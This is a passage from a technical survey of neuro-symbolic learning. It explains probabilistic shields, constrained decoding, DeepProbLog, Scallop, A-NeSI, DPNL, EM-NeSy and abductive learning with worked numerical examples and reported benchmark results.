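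Suppose a warehouse robot is next to a staircase. If it moves forward, it has a 0.1 chance of falling. Otherwise, it reaches a square where the risk of a later fall is 0.02 even with the safest behaviour. The total risk of moving forward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 0.12. Turning always leads to a square with a risk of 0.02. If the designer's limit is 0.05, the shield permits turning and blocks moving forward.

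The shield can show the agent only the permitted actions, or it can let the agent choose and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one, such as braking. In the second case, the textbook advises that the agent learn from the action that took place, not only from the one it proposed. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also requires a shield to change an action only when necessary, so an agent that already acts safely behaves exactly as it would without one. If no action meets the limit, Pranger and Könighofer's shield falls back on the least risky one.

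With a limit of 0.05, the agent's overall chance of an accident can still exceed 5%. The calculation assumes that the agent will be as careful as possible after the current action, but the agent may go on to choose another barely permitted one. Ten actions in a row, each with an immediate 5% risk, would lead to an accident about 40% of the time. A limit of zero avoids this problem, but in an unpredictable environment it may leave the agent with no permitted action.

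The risk calculation can be slow, but the program runs it once, before training, and stores the results. Building the model is the larger obstacle, since it can take considerable effort and expertise. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* instead estimates the model from the agent's experience. This creates a conflict between safety and exploration, because the agent has to try unfamiliar actions to learn which are safe.

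### Constrained decoding for language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. In constrained decoding, a program works out from the text so far which tokens could still lead to a valid result, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. Suppose a form accepts only "red", "amber" or "green", and the model gives "red" 0.3, "green" 0.2 and "probably" 0.5. The program removes "probably" and rescales the rest, which gives "red" 0.6 and "green" 0.4.

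This is the same idea as the semantic probabilistic layer, and Konathala and colleagues mention Ctrl-G, a system for controlled text generation, as an application of it. But removing impossible tokens at each step can give different probabilities from removing whole invalid texts and rescaling. Suppose a model begins with word A 60% of the time and with word B 40% of the time. Only a tenth of the texts that begin with A are valid, while all those that begin with B are. If the program only removes impossible tokens at each step, the model still begins with A 60% of the time. If it removed whole invalid texts and rescaled, A would have a probability of 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.40), or 13%. Step-by-step removal can therefore make a model produce valid text that it would otherwise rarely write. Exact rescaling requires a sum over all possible continuations, which is usually far too large to compute.

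Constrained decoding can prevent many of the translation errors that stop a formal program from running, but it can't detect a well-formed statement with the wrong meaning, such as the AlphaGeometry problem with the right angle at the wrong corner.

### What the guarantee covers

In the traffic-light example, the semantic probabilistic layer gave "green only" a probability of 0.78. If the light was red, the output still obeys the rule, but a car that relied on it would drive through a red light. The rule restricts which labels can occur together, but it doesn't connect any label to the image. A shield has the same weakness, because it looks up the risk of the state that the sensors report. According to Marra and colleagues, a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment.

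Marconato and colleagues point out that this also affects formal verification. An engineer might prove that a car always stops when the network detects a pedestrian. If the network has learned to classify pedestrians as red lights, the proof is valid but doesn't cover real pedestrians.

Enforcement can also hide a useful warning. Before the layer was applied, the network gave more than half of its probability to an impossible combination, which suggests that it misread the image. Someone who sees only "green, 78%" cannot know this. Engineers can keep the information by recording Z or the original outputs.

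A mistaken rule does more damage as a hard constraint than as a penalty, because enough contrary examples can outweigh a penalty, but no amount of data can overrule a hard constraint. The sample rules in *PiShield* forbid red and yellow on the same traffic light, but British lights show both just before they turn green. Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly strict constraints can worsen performance. *ROAD-R* leaves out the rule "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because people don't always obey it. A layer that enforced this rule could prevent the system from reporting a pedestrian who crosses elsewhere.

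## Learning-reasoning: training a network through probabilistic logic

In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, the semantic probabilistic layer learned from examples with complete labels. MNIST addition has labels only for the sums, but DeepProbLog can still train the digit reader because it uses the network's outputs as probabilities in a logic program. The program calculates the probability of the known sum, and training adjusts the network to increase it.

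### A logic program with a network inside

DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, an older language in which facts can have probabilities. In ProbLog's version of the burglar-alarm program, a burglary has probability 0.1, an earthquake has probability 0.2, and Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5. To find the probability that Mary calls, ProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the possible worlds in which she does. At least one cause of the alarm occurs with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, so Mary calls with probability 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14.

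In DeepProbLog, a network can supply these numbers. Manhaeve and colleagues call the link between the two a neural predicate, and for digits it takes one line:

`nn(m_digit, [X], Y, [0,...,9]) :: digit(X, Y).`

The network `m_digit` takes the image X and returns a probability for each value of Y from 0 to 9. The network and the one-line addition rule make up the whole program. For longer numbers, *DeepProbLog* (2018) adds a rule that combines the digits into a number by multiplying by ten and adding.

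### A worked example with three digits

Suppose that the only digits are 0, 1 and 2, and that the network gives two images these probabilities:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Second image | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The label says that the sum is 2. Three pairs of digits fit:

| Pair | Calculation | Probability | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.03 | 7% |
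| 1 and 1 | 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.35 | 83% |
| 2 and 0 | 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.04 | 10% |
| Total | | 0.42 | 100% |

The loss is −log 0.42, or about 0.87, which is the semantic loss for the formula "the two digits add up to 2". Unlike semantic-loss training, DeepProbLog keeps the program after training and uses it to calculate the answer.

Training lowers the loss by raising the total. If the first image's probability of being a 1 rises slightly, the total rises by half as much, because the second image has a probability of 0.5 of being a 1. The slopes for 0 and 2 are 0.3 and 0.2. All three slopes are positive, but the softmax makes the probabilities add up to one, so they can't all rise. The resulting push on each of the network's scores is the digit's share of the credit minus its current probability:

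| Digit | First image: probability | Credit | Push | Second image: probability | Credit | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | +0.13 | 0.50 | 0.83 | +0.33 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.23 |

Training therefore pushes both images towards 1. The push is stronger for the second image because the network was less sure about it.

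If the images show a 2 and a 0, this step makes the network worse, and examples whose sums narrow down the digits more have to correct it. Those examples matter most at the start. If an untrained network gives every digit a probability of one third, the three pairs that add up to 2 are equally likely, so a sum of 2 doesn't change the network. Sums of 0 and 4 determine both digits, and sums of 1 and 3 each rule out one digit, so these sums get the training started.

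With all ten digits and about 30,000 training pairs, Manhaeve and colleagues' system got 97.2% of the sums right, compared with 93.5% for a network that predicted one of the 19 possible sums directly. For two-digit numbers, the accuracies were 95.2% and 60.9%. These accuracies are for sums, and Marconato and colleagues warn that correct sums can come from wrong digits.

The logic program can also have adjustable probabilities. In one experiment, Manhaeve and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with random numbers and wrote the program to allow for random labels, without specifying how common they were. When 60% of the labels were random, the program learned an estimate of 61.8%, and the system still got 94.1% of the clean test sums right, compared with 52.7% for the direct network. Anyone can read this estimate in the trained program and tell from its name what it means, which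 is rarely possible with a number inside a neural network.

### The cost of adding up every combination

The total of 0.42 is a weighted model count, and calculating such counts is #P-hard in general. #P is a class of counting problems, such as finding how many assignments satisfy a formula. Counting the satisfying assignments is at least as hard as the NP problem of deciding whether one exists, and no known method is fast for every formula.

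*A-NeSI* (van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues, 2022) shows how quickly the number of pairs with a given sum grows as the numbers get longer. Six pairs of single digits add up to 13, and 64 pairs of two-digit numbers add up to 135. Each further digit multiplies the number of pairs by about ten, so for 15-digit numbers, a program listing them all would have to list around 10¹⁵ pairs for every training example.

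DeepProbLog reduces the work by compiling the formula into a circuit, as Xu and colleagues do for the semantic loss. The circuit for the worked example adds the results of three multiplications. Each node stores its value and the slopes of that value, calculated with the ordinary rules for differentiating sums and products. The circuit depends only on the label, so examples with the same sum can share one, and single-digit addition needs only 19 circuits. In Manhaeve and colleagues' tests, preparing and compiling the program took 0.01 seconds per example for addition and 1.3 seconds for a simplified poker game. Evaluating the network and the finished circuit took 0.002 and 0.05 seconds, respectively.

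Compiling a circuit can take exponential time, and the finished circuit runs poorly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast when they perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Circuits are irregular, so many systems evaluate them one node at a time on an ordinary processor. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) rearranges the circuit into layers, each containing only additions or only multiplications, so that a GPU can calculate a whole layer at once. It also merges circuits that share parts, such as the 19 circuits for addition. The paper reports speedups of several orders of magnitude, but the circuit still has to be compiled first.

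### Keeping only the likeliest proofs

Scallop, a programming language for combining networks with logical rules, keeps only the k most probable proofs of each conclusion. In the worked example, each pair of digits is one proof. With k = 1, Scallop keeps "1 and 1" and puts the probability of the label at 0.35. With k = 2, it also keeps "2 and 0", which gives 0.39. With k = 3, it gives the exact probability, 0.42.

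The missing proofs also change the training signal. With k = 1, only "1 and 1" gets credit, so the push towards 1 grows from 0.13 to 0.30 for the first image and from 0.33 to 0.50 for the second. If the correct pair is 2 and 0, it gets no credit. The risk of dropping the correct pair is greatest early in training. With ten digits and an untrained network, ten equally probable pairs add up to 9, and k = 3 keeps an arbitrary three of them.

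Li, Huang and Naik (2023), in *Scallop*, measured how much time the shortcut saves. Their tasks add two, three or four single digits, and the table gives the seconds needed for one pass through the training data:

| Digits to add | DeepProbLog | Scallop, k = 3 | Scallop, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 21,430 | 72 | 185 |
| Three | 30,898 | 71 | 1,430 |
| Four | Timed out | 77 | 4,329 |

With four digits, DeepProbLog took 40 days for about 4,000 examples. Li and colleagues recommend starting with k = 3 because the exact calculation on the kept proofs slows sharply as k grows.

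Scallop also has faster settings that don't calculate true probabilities. One takes the smaller of two values instead of multiplying them, and the larger instead of adding them, as in Gödel logic. It would give the worked example a score of 0.5. This setting gave the best accuracy on CLEVR and on a task with handwritten formulas, so a more exact calculation doesn't always train a better network. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) examines Scallop's robustness.

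### Training a second network to estimate the sum

A-NeSI replaces the exact calculation with a second neural network, which learns to estimate the result. Producing its training data takes very little computation. A program generates probabilities for the digits, draws digits at random according to those probabilities, and adds them up. It might draw a 1 and a 2 from the probabilities in the worked example, for a sum of 3. The second network receives only the probabilities and learns to predict the sum. If it is trained well, it should give a sum of 2 a probability of about 0.42.

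The digit reader then trains through this network instead of a circuit. The second network predicts the sum one digit at a time to keep the output small. For 15-digit numbers, it needs 152 outputs instead of one for each of the roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ possible sums.

Van Krieken and colleagues report these accuracies on sums:

| Digits per number | 1 | 2 | 4 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 97.2% | 95.2% | Timed out | Timed out |
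| A-NeSI | 97.7% | 96.0% | 92.6% | 75.9% |
| Expected if 99% of digits are read correctly | 98.0% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 74.0% |

The last row helps explain why accuracy falls as the numbers get longer. A 15-digit sum counts as correct only if the system reads all 30 images correctly, and a digit reader with 99% accuracy per image would do so with a probability of about 0.74 (0.99³⁰). The digit reader therefore seems to be about as good after training on long numbers as on short ones.

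A-NeSI achieved these figures by using the second network only during training and the real addition program afterwards. When the second network also produced the final answers, accuracy on 15-digit numbers fell to 54.7%. Keeping the real program also makes answers easier to check, because people can inspect the digits and the addition.

The main weakness is that the invented probabilities must come from a suitable distribution, which Van Krieken calls a significant limitation. When the program used only probabilities that the digit reader had produced, accuracy on 15-digit numbers was close to zero. A suitable distribution is harder to find when the concepts depend strongly on each other. On Warcraft maps of 30 by 30 squares, A-NeSI alone found the optimal route 17% of the time, probably because the second network's estimates were too inaccurate.

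### Searching with guaranteed bounds

*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) presents a search that reports how far its estimate is from the exact probability, which neither Scallop nor A-NeSI does. The search fills in the digits one at a time and runs a check, called an oracle, after each one. The oracle returns "yes" if every way of filling in the remaining digits gives the target sum, "no" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise. The search continues only where the result is "undecided".

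This can save a lot of work. With ten digits and a target of 2, a first digit of 7 is already too large, so the search doesn't try any second digit. With longer numbers, if the last digits are 4 and 5 but the target ends in 3, the search can skip every combination of the other digits.

The search can also stop early and give a range that is certain to contain the exact answer. Suppose it begins the worked example with the case where the first digit is 1. This case has a probability of 0.7, of which 0.35 leads to a sum of 2 and 0.35 doesn't. The remaining 0.3 hasn't been searched yet, so the answer lies between 0.35 and 0.65. After the case where the first digit is 2, the range narrows to between 0.39 and 0.49. With k = 1, Scallop would give only the figure 0.35.

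Valentin and colleagues compared the methods with similar, fairly short training. The table shows accuracy on sums, with the average reasoning time per training example in brackets:

| Method | 2 digits per number | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 91.0% (0.48 s) | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out |
| Scallop, k likeliest proofs | 82.6% (0.02 s) | 75.2% (0.95 s) | Timed out | Timed out |
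| A-NeSI, with explanations | 89.5% (0.02 s) | 77.1% (0.02 s) | 65.8% (0.03 s) | 70.2% (0.03 s) |
| DPNL, exact | 91.0% (0.03 s) | 87.4% (0.48 s) | 83.2% (6.13 s) | Timed out |
| DPNL, with a time limit | 91.2% (0.01 s) | 86.4% (0.03 s) | 82.7% (0.27 s) | 72.3% (1.94 s) |

DPNL's lead at three and four digits shows that it learns more from a short training run. A-NeSI may be at least as accurate in the end, since it reached 92.6% on four-digit numbers in its own, much longer test. At eight digits, where all the methods trained for longer, the two are about level, but DPNL's results varied far more between runs, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points against 3 for A-NeSI.

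Valentin and colleagues also tested the methods on identifying plants from the edge, shape and texture of a leaf. DPNL identified 80.8% of the plants correctly, the exact version of Scallop 76.9% and DeepProbLog 43.3%. All three should calculate the same probabilities from the same network outputs, so the gap between DPNL and DeepProbLog must come from something other than better reasoning, such as the training settings. REINFORCE, a simple method that samples feature values and rewards the network when they lead to the right plant, scored 79.6%.

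### Why the reasoner need not be differentiable

Addition of whole numbers has no useful slope, but the worked example still produced a gradient because the addition rule only decides which pairs count toward the total probability. That total is a sum of products of the network's probabilities, so one can differentiate it without differentiating the rule. The same is true of DPNL, whose oracle can be any program that gives correct answers.

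*EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) separates the reasoner from the gradient completely. It uses a form of expectation-maximisation, the procedure that pLogicNet also uses. The reasoner first calculates each digit's share of the credit, and the network then trains towards those shares as if they were labels. For the first image in the worked example, the targets are 0.07 for the digit 0, 0.83 for 1 and 0.10 for 2.

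Seibt and colleagues prove that, when the shares are exact, this gives the same gradient as differentiating through the reasoner. The worked example shows why, since each push was already the credit minus the current probability. The practical advantage is that the reasoner only has to output the shares, so engineers can use existing inference software without making it differentiable.

To test this, Seibt and colleagues used belief propagation, a method that passes probabilities between neighbouring parts of a problem. It suits addition very well. Someone adding two long numbers by hand works column by column and only has to remember the carry, and a program can handle the probabilities in a similar way. The calculation is exact for addition, and it avoids listing the pairs of numbers. The table shows accuracy on sums, with the training time in brackets:

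| Method | 4 digits per number | 15 digits | 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-NeSI | 93.3% (26 min) | 55.9% (58 min) | Failed |
| Belief propagation, gradient through the reasoner | 92.2% (2.2 min) | 72.8% (7.9 min) | 11.6% (36 min) |
| Belief propagation, EM-NeSy | 92.5% (1.3 min) | 74.9% (2.0 min) | 9.2% (8.5 min) |
| EM-NeSy, likeliest explanation only | 33.4% (1.3 min) | 30.4% (2.4 min) | 0% (13 min) |

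At 100 digits, a network that read 99% of digits correctly would get only about 13% of the sums right, so 9.2% and 11.6% are better than they look. EM-NeSy also cut peak memory use at that size from 91 to 36 gigabytes. A-NeSI's 55.9% on 15-digit numbers is well below the 75.9% reported in its own paper, which suggests that it is sensitive to its setup.

In the last row, training gave all the credit to the likeliest explanation, as Scallop does with k = 1. The network often converged to a poor solution, and results varied greatly between runs. Abductive learning also trains on definite guesses, known as pseudo-labels, but chooses them differently.

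These results make multi-digit addition a questionable test of scaling, because a program that works column by column can do it easily without listing the exponentially many combinations. Sudoku has no such shortcut, because every cell belongs to a row, a column and a block that overlap with others. In tests of whether a method could tell if a 9 by 9 grid of handwritten digits was a valid Sudoku, EM-NeSy with belief propagation failed. DPNL with a time limit got 75.7% right and A-NeSI 72.3%, compared with 50% for guessing, and both used a pretrained digit reader.

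Marra and colleagues argue that neuro-symbolic methods may still scale even though exact inference is difficult, because approximations and problem-specific shortcuts are often available. The addition results support this, but they also show that somebody has to find the right shortcut for each problem.

### The dispute over independence

In the worked example, the probability of "1 and 1" was 0.7 × 0.5. Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the digits are independent given the images. DPNL, A-NeSI and the standard DeepProbLog program for addition all make this assumption.

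Critics object that a model that treats the digits as independent can't represent some reasonable kinds of uncertainty. Suppose that the sum is 2 and the images could equally well be "0 and 2" or "2 and 0". The model would have to give 0 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each for both images. But this also gives "0 and 0" and "2 and 2" a probability of 0.25 each, so the correct sum has a probability of only 0.5. The model can raise this to 1 only by putting all the probability on a single pair, even if nothing in the data favours that pair.

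*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) proves that the independence assumption biases models towards definite answers. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) prove that a model with independent concepts can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations of them. They conclude that such a model can't recognise when several interpretations of its concepts fit the labels equally well. If so, a user who relies on the model's stated confidence could trust a concept whose interpretation was set arbitrarily during training.

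Marra and colleagues reply that independence is a modelling choice that the field does not require. Several neuro-symbolic systems let concepts depend on each other directly. In DeepProbLog, the basic random choices are independent, but rules can connect them through a shared cause. A programmer could add a hidden choice with two equally probable outcomes, one leading to "0 and 2" and the other to "2 and 0". The label would then have a probability of 1, while each pair would have a probability of 0.5.

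Van Krieken and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers, such as Faronius and Dos Martires, question how often the assumption limits real systems. It probably does little harm in ordinary MNIST addition, because each digit is usually clear from its own image, so a good classifier has little uncertainty to represent.

Marra and colleagues accept that the critics' results apply to models that impose independence, and the critics' proofs concern only those models, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* notes that dropping the assumption makes inference much more complex. A more expressive model also doesn't necessarily use its extra freedom. In the example with the hidden choice, training could make both outcomes lead to "0 and 2", and the loss would be just as low.

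## Learning-reasoning: correcting a network's guesses by abduction

When only the sum of two digit images is known, DeepProbLog spreads the training signal across every pair of digits that adds up to it. Abductive learning usually picks one such pair and trains the network on it as if a person had labelled the images with those digits.

Abduction means working back from an observation to something that would explain it. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of wet shoes. Wet grass makes shoes wet, and rain or a sprinkler makes grass wet, so either could explain the wet shoes. If it didn't rain last night, the sprinkler is the only explanation left. In MNIST addition, the sum is the observation and the digits are the explanation.

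Training repeats four steps:

1. The network gives each image its most probable label. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
2. A symbolic reasoner checks whether the pseudo-labels lead to the known answer under the rules.
3. If they don't, the reasoner looks for labels that do, and chooses the set closest to the network's guess.
4. The network trains on the revised labels with an ordinary classification loss.

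### One round of the loop

Suppose the network reads two images as 2 and 6, but the known sum is 9. Of the ten pairs that fit, eight would change both digits, while (3, 6) and (2, 7) each change only one. Counting changes therefore leaves a tie, and the network's confidence can break it:

| | Probabilities from the network |
|---|---|
| First image | 0.5 for 2, 0.4 for 3, 0.1 for 8 |
| Second image | 0.9 for 6, 0.05 for 7, 0.05 for 5 |

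The pair (3, 6) has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and (2, 7) has 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The reasoner chooses (3, 6), and the network trains on those labels. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this product of probabilities as the standard way to choose.

Choosing the pair with the fewest changes and choosing the most probable pair can give different answers. If the network gave similar probabilities to 2 and 4 for the first image, and to 6 and 5 for the second, (4, 5) could be the most probable pair even though it changes both digits.

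If the images really show a 2 and a 7, this round trains the network to read that 2 as a 3 and that 7 as a 6. The next time, it may read the pair as (3, 6) straight away. The sum is then right, so the reasoner changes nothing. Only other examples can undo the mistake, such as a similar 2 next to a clear 0 with a known sum of 2. Hu and colleagues call this reinforcement of wrong labels a "vicious cycle".

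The risk grows with the number of candidates. There are 87 candidate pairs of two-digit numbers that add up to 86. With very few candidates, the choice of method hardly matters. *Deciphering Raw Data in Neuro-Symbolic Learning with Provable Guarantees* (2023) compares four methods on tasks with at most four candidates: choosing at random, choosing the most probable, changing the fewest labels, and averaging the loss over all candidates. All four reached more than 98% accuracy.

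### Learning unknown rules from handwritten equations

Abduction can also fill in missing rules. *Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2019) models its main experiment on Charles Bowditch's decipherment of a Mayan calendar. Bowditch replaced unknown signs with numbers that looked similar, then calculated whether the dates agreed.

In the experiment, each example is a row of images that forms an equation, labelled correct or incorrect. Dai and colleagues told the system that the symbols were 0, 1, + and =, that every equation had the form X + Y = Z, and that the calculation ran digit by digit from the right. They didn't tell it which image showed which symbol, or what "+" meant. The "+" could mean binary addition, where 1 + 1 = 10, or a logical operation such as exclusive-or, where 1 + 1 = 0. There are 24 ways to match the images to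 the symbols and 64 possible sets of calculation rules, which makes 1,536 combinations.

An untrained network might read five images as 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, which isn't an equation. A search program then blanks out the symbols most likely to be wrong, here the second and fourth, and the reasoner fills the gaps with + and =. It also infers the rule 1 + 1 = 1, which would make the equation correct. The rule may be wrong, but the network can now start learning what + and = look like.

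Dai and colleagues limited how many symbols the reasoner could change, to at most two in the 2018 version. Without a limit, the reasoner could satisfy the rules by replacing every symbol, regardless of what the images showed.

Checking all the equations together would take too long, so the reasoner works on small samples, and each sample produces its own set of rules. Some sets are incomplete. For example, the single rule 1 + 0 = 1 explains both 1 + 10 = 11 and 11 + 100 = 111. The system therefore keeps 50 sets and trains a second, small network to classify equations by which sets they satisfy. A person can read each set of rules, but the second network produces the final answer, which isn't a proof.

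The data contained 300 equations of each length from 5 to 26 symbols. Dai and colleagues compared their system with three neural networks: a transformer, a bidirectional LSTM (an older type of network for sequences) and a Differentiable Neural Computer, which has an external memory. The accuracy of all three fell quickly towards chance as the equations got longer. Abductive learning was clearly more accurate, and training it only on the 1,200 shortest equations made no significant difference. In the 2018 version, which was also trained only on equations of five to eight symbols, accuracy stayed above 80% even on the longest equations.

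Forty volunteers also did worse than the system, but they took a simplified test with only ten equations, so the comparison is loose. They had no trouble telling the symbols apart, and Dai and colleagues attribute the gap to mistakes the volunteers made in checking whether rules were consistent.

Dai and colleagues report that the system learned the correct rules for the hidden operations. However, the labels don't always determine which symbol is 0 and which is 1. If the operation is exclusive-or, a network could read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. The rule 1 + 1 = 0 would become 0 + 0 = 1, and the full set of swapped rules would fit the equations equally well. Marconato and colleagues trace such ambiguities to symmetries in the rules.

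Reusing an image reader trained on addition let the system learn exclusive-or much faster, with similar final accuracy. Reusing the learned rules with different characters also saved time, but the network still had to learn the characters without labels, which was considerably harder.

A second experiment used chessboards on which images of digits stood for queens, rooks and bishops. Each board was labelled only as valid or invalid. An image network alone classified 73.6% of the boards correctly, while abductive learning classified between 97.6% and 98.1% correctly, depending on which of three symbolic reasoners it used. Reviewers accepted the paper for NeurIPS 2019 despite what they called the "toy-ish nature" of the experiments.

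*Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data* (2020) describes Meta_Abd, which learns a logic program from sequences of MNIST images and their sums or products. Meta_Abd scores each explanation by combining the network's probability for the digits with a term that depends on the program's size. A larger program therefore scores higher than a smaller one only if the network gives its digits a much higher probability.

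### A dictionary instead of rules

In *Abductive Learning with Ground Knowledge Base*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2021) use a list of English words to correct a network that reads handwriting, since such a list is easy to obtain and spelling rules are hard to write. They call the list a ground knowledge base because it contains specific facts, such as "'have' is a valid word", and no general rules.

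Suppose the network reads a word as "hawe". Both "have" and "hawk" are one letter away, so the program chooses the one to which the network gives a higher probability. The network then trains on that word.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on a collection of 115,320 images of handwritten words, after removing the shortest words. The network first trained on a small share of labelled images, and then used the rest without labels. In self-training, the main alternative, a network trains on its own most confident guesses. The table shows accuracy on test words:

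| Method | 5% labelled | 15% labelled | 25% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 26.2% | 51.5% | 59.2% |
| Self-training | 46.1% | 63.6% | 67.7% |
| Abduction with a dictionary | 61.5% | 71.3% | 72.0% |

The network scored 74.2% when it had labels for every training image. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because only their method used a dictionary. The dictionary also came from the labels of the whole collection, so it included every test word and no irrelevant ones. A general English dictionary would probably help less.

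The loop improves a network if the revised labels are more accurate than the network's guesses, and makes it worse if they are less accurate. Either effect compounds, because each round starts from the guesses of the network trained in the previous one. Cai and colleagues varied the network's initial accuracy and found a threshold below which training did harm. The threshold was lower when the program took the network's confidence into account, and when valid answers were sparse. Sparsity probably helps because a badly misread word is still closest to the right one if few other words resemble it.

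### Introducing the rules in stages

Hu and colleagues reduce the number of candidates by starting with only some of the rules. For addition, the first stage might cover only the digits 0 and 1. The next stage begins once the network recognises each of those digits better than chance.

They tested this on addition with small colour photographs, in which ten kinds of object stood for the ten digits. A harder version used 16 kinds of object for hexadecimal digits. Every method trained for 5,000 steps, with a limit of 12 hours. The table includes A³BL, a variant of abductive learning that considers all the candidates instead of choosing one. It shows accuracy, with the training time in brackets:

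| Method | 1 digit per number | 2 digits | 4 digits | 1 hexadecimal digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 7.6% (270 min) | Timed out | Timed out | 6.6% (214 min) |
| Abductive learning | 70.1% (13 min) | 74.5% (27 min) | 73.1% (254 min) | 60.9% (21 min) |
| A³BL | 72.1% (21 min) | 75.6% (29 min) | 73.3% (291 min) | 22.5% (31 min) |
| Rules in stages | 71.8% (16 min) | 76.7% (22 min) | 76.3% (133 min) | 63.0% (16 min) |

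Introducing the rules in stages saved the most time on long numbers but improved accuracy only slightly. At each stage, the method trains on examples that contain only the digits covered so far. Selecting those examples seems to require some information about the hidden digits, which ordinary abductive learning doesn't need.

DeepProbLog's poor accuracy is probably due to the training setup, because A³BL also uses all the candidates and scored 72.1% on the same task. The hexadecimal result shows that using all the candidates isn't always safer, at least in a short training run.

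The staged method helped more when the labels carried less information. In a chess task where the label recorded only whether any piece attacked another, the method raised accuracy from 73.8% to 86.8%. Hu and colleagues also applied it to 687 criminal court records. The network identified factors such as "voluntary surrender" and "repeat offense", and legal rules converted them into a sentence length. With 10% of the data used for pretraining, the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, rose from 0.895 to 0.904. This difference is within the variation between runs.

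### One explanation or all of them

An abductive reasoner only has to return symbols that fit the rules. It doesn't need gradients or probabilities, so Dai and colleagues could switch between three existing reasoners. DeepProbLog's rules don't have to be differentiable either, but its reasoner has to calculate probabilities over all the explanations.

Limiting the number of changes can also greatly reduce the search. Adding two 15-digit numbers involves 30 images, and there are 35,505 ways to change one or two digits, compared with about 10¹⁵ pairs of numbers that fit a typical sum. But an untrained network gets most digits wrong, so a repair with only two changes will rarely exist at first. Dai and colleagues start with short equations, where this is less of a problem. Versions that list every candidate before choosing one lose most of the benefit of a smaller search.

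Training on only one explanation is less reliable. For example, the version of EM-NeSy that trained on only the most likely explanation often settled on a poor solution. *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (2026) describes NeuroLog, which uses abduction to find every explanation and then trains the network on all of them with the semantic loss. This approach still works with any suitable reasoner, but the number of explanations can again become unmanageable.

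### When a wrong choice becomes permanent

A network can still settle on a wrong explanation when every explanation gets a share of the credit. Gao and Jiang (2026) studied this in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*. They divided 24 photographs of birds and cats into groups of four and gave the system only the number of cats in each group. The counts fit 9,216 different labelings of the photographs.

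Gao and Jiang trained 96 networks, using four versions of the update rule from each starting point. All 96 matched the counts, but 93 mislabelled at least one photograph. Networks that differed only in the update rule typically disagreed on 10 of the 24 labels.

They also proved that, in a simplified model, further training can't change any label once the total probability of all the labellings that satisfy the rules exceeds one half. This holds provided that the training steps are small enough and no two valid labellings differ in just one place. MNIST addition meets the second condition, because changing one digit changes the sum.

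The proof considers the moment a label flips, when its probability must pass through 0.5. Whatever the other labels are, at most one of the label's two values can satisfy the rules, so the total probability of the labelings that satisfy the rules can't be more than one half at that moment. Training only raises this total, so once it exceeds one half, no label can flip. When Gao and Jiang changed the update rule after this point, all 288 continued runs kept their labels, including the wrong ones.

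Training can fail even if only the correct labels satisfy every rule. In another experiment, each photograph belonged to one pair of two cats or two birds and to eight mixed pairs of a cat and a bird. A count of zero or two cats determines both labels, but with a count of one, either photograph could be the cat. If the network favours the wrong labels, training on the mixed pairs reinforces its mistake. When mixed pairs carried 90% of the weight in the loss, all 96 runs found the correct labels. At 98%, 25 runs ended with every bird labelled as a cat and every cat as a bird.

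These experiments trained only the network's last layer, but the choice of explanation also varied in ordinary training of the whole network. Gao and Jiang trained the network on 1,024 photographs with two standard optimisers, SGD and Adam. When both results matched all the counts, they typically differed on 90 labels. The errors carried over to new photographs, where accuracy fell by about one percentage point for each additional percentage point of mislabelled training images.

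## What people can read in each kind of system, and whether it is faithful

Most of Gao and Jiang's networks matched every count but still mislabelled some photographs, and a user could discover this only by reading the individual labels. Not every system has such labels to read. It depends on which parts are still running when the system makes a prediction:

| System | What a user can read | Does the readable part produce the answer? |
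|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover with a network, such as AlphaProof | Every step of the proof | Yes |
| Network that turns images or text into symbols for a program | The symbols, the program and its intermediate results | Yes |
| Network trained with a rule penalty | The answer, and any concepts that the designer made it output | Not necessarily |
| Network with a rule-enforcing layer or shield | The rules, and the outputs they changed | Partly: the rules exclude some answers and the network chooses among the rest |
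| DeepProbLog | The probability of each concept, and the rules that combine them | Yes |
| Abductive learning | The predicted concepts and the rules, including any that the system learned | Usually |

The last row needs its "usually" because, in Dai and colleagues' experiment with handwritten equations, a second network made the final decision.

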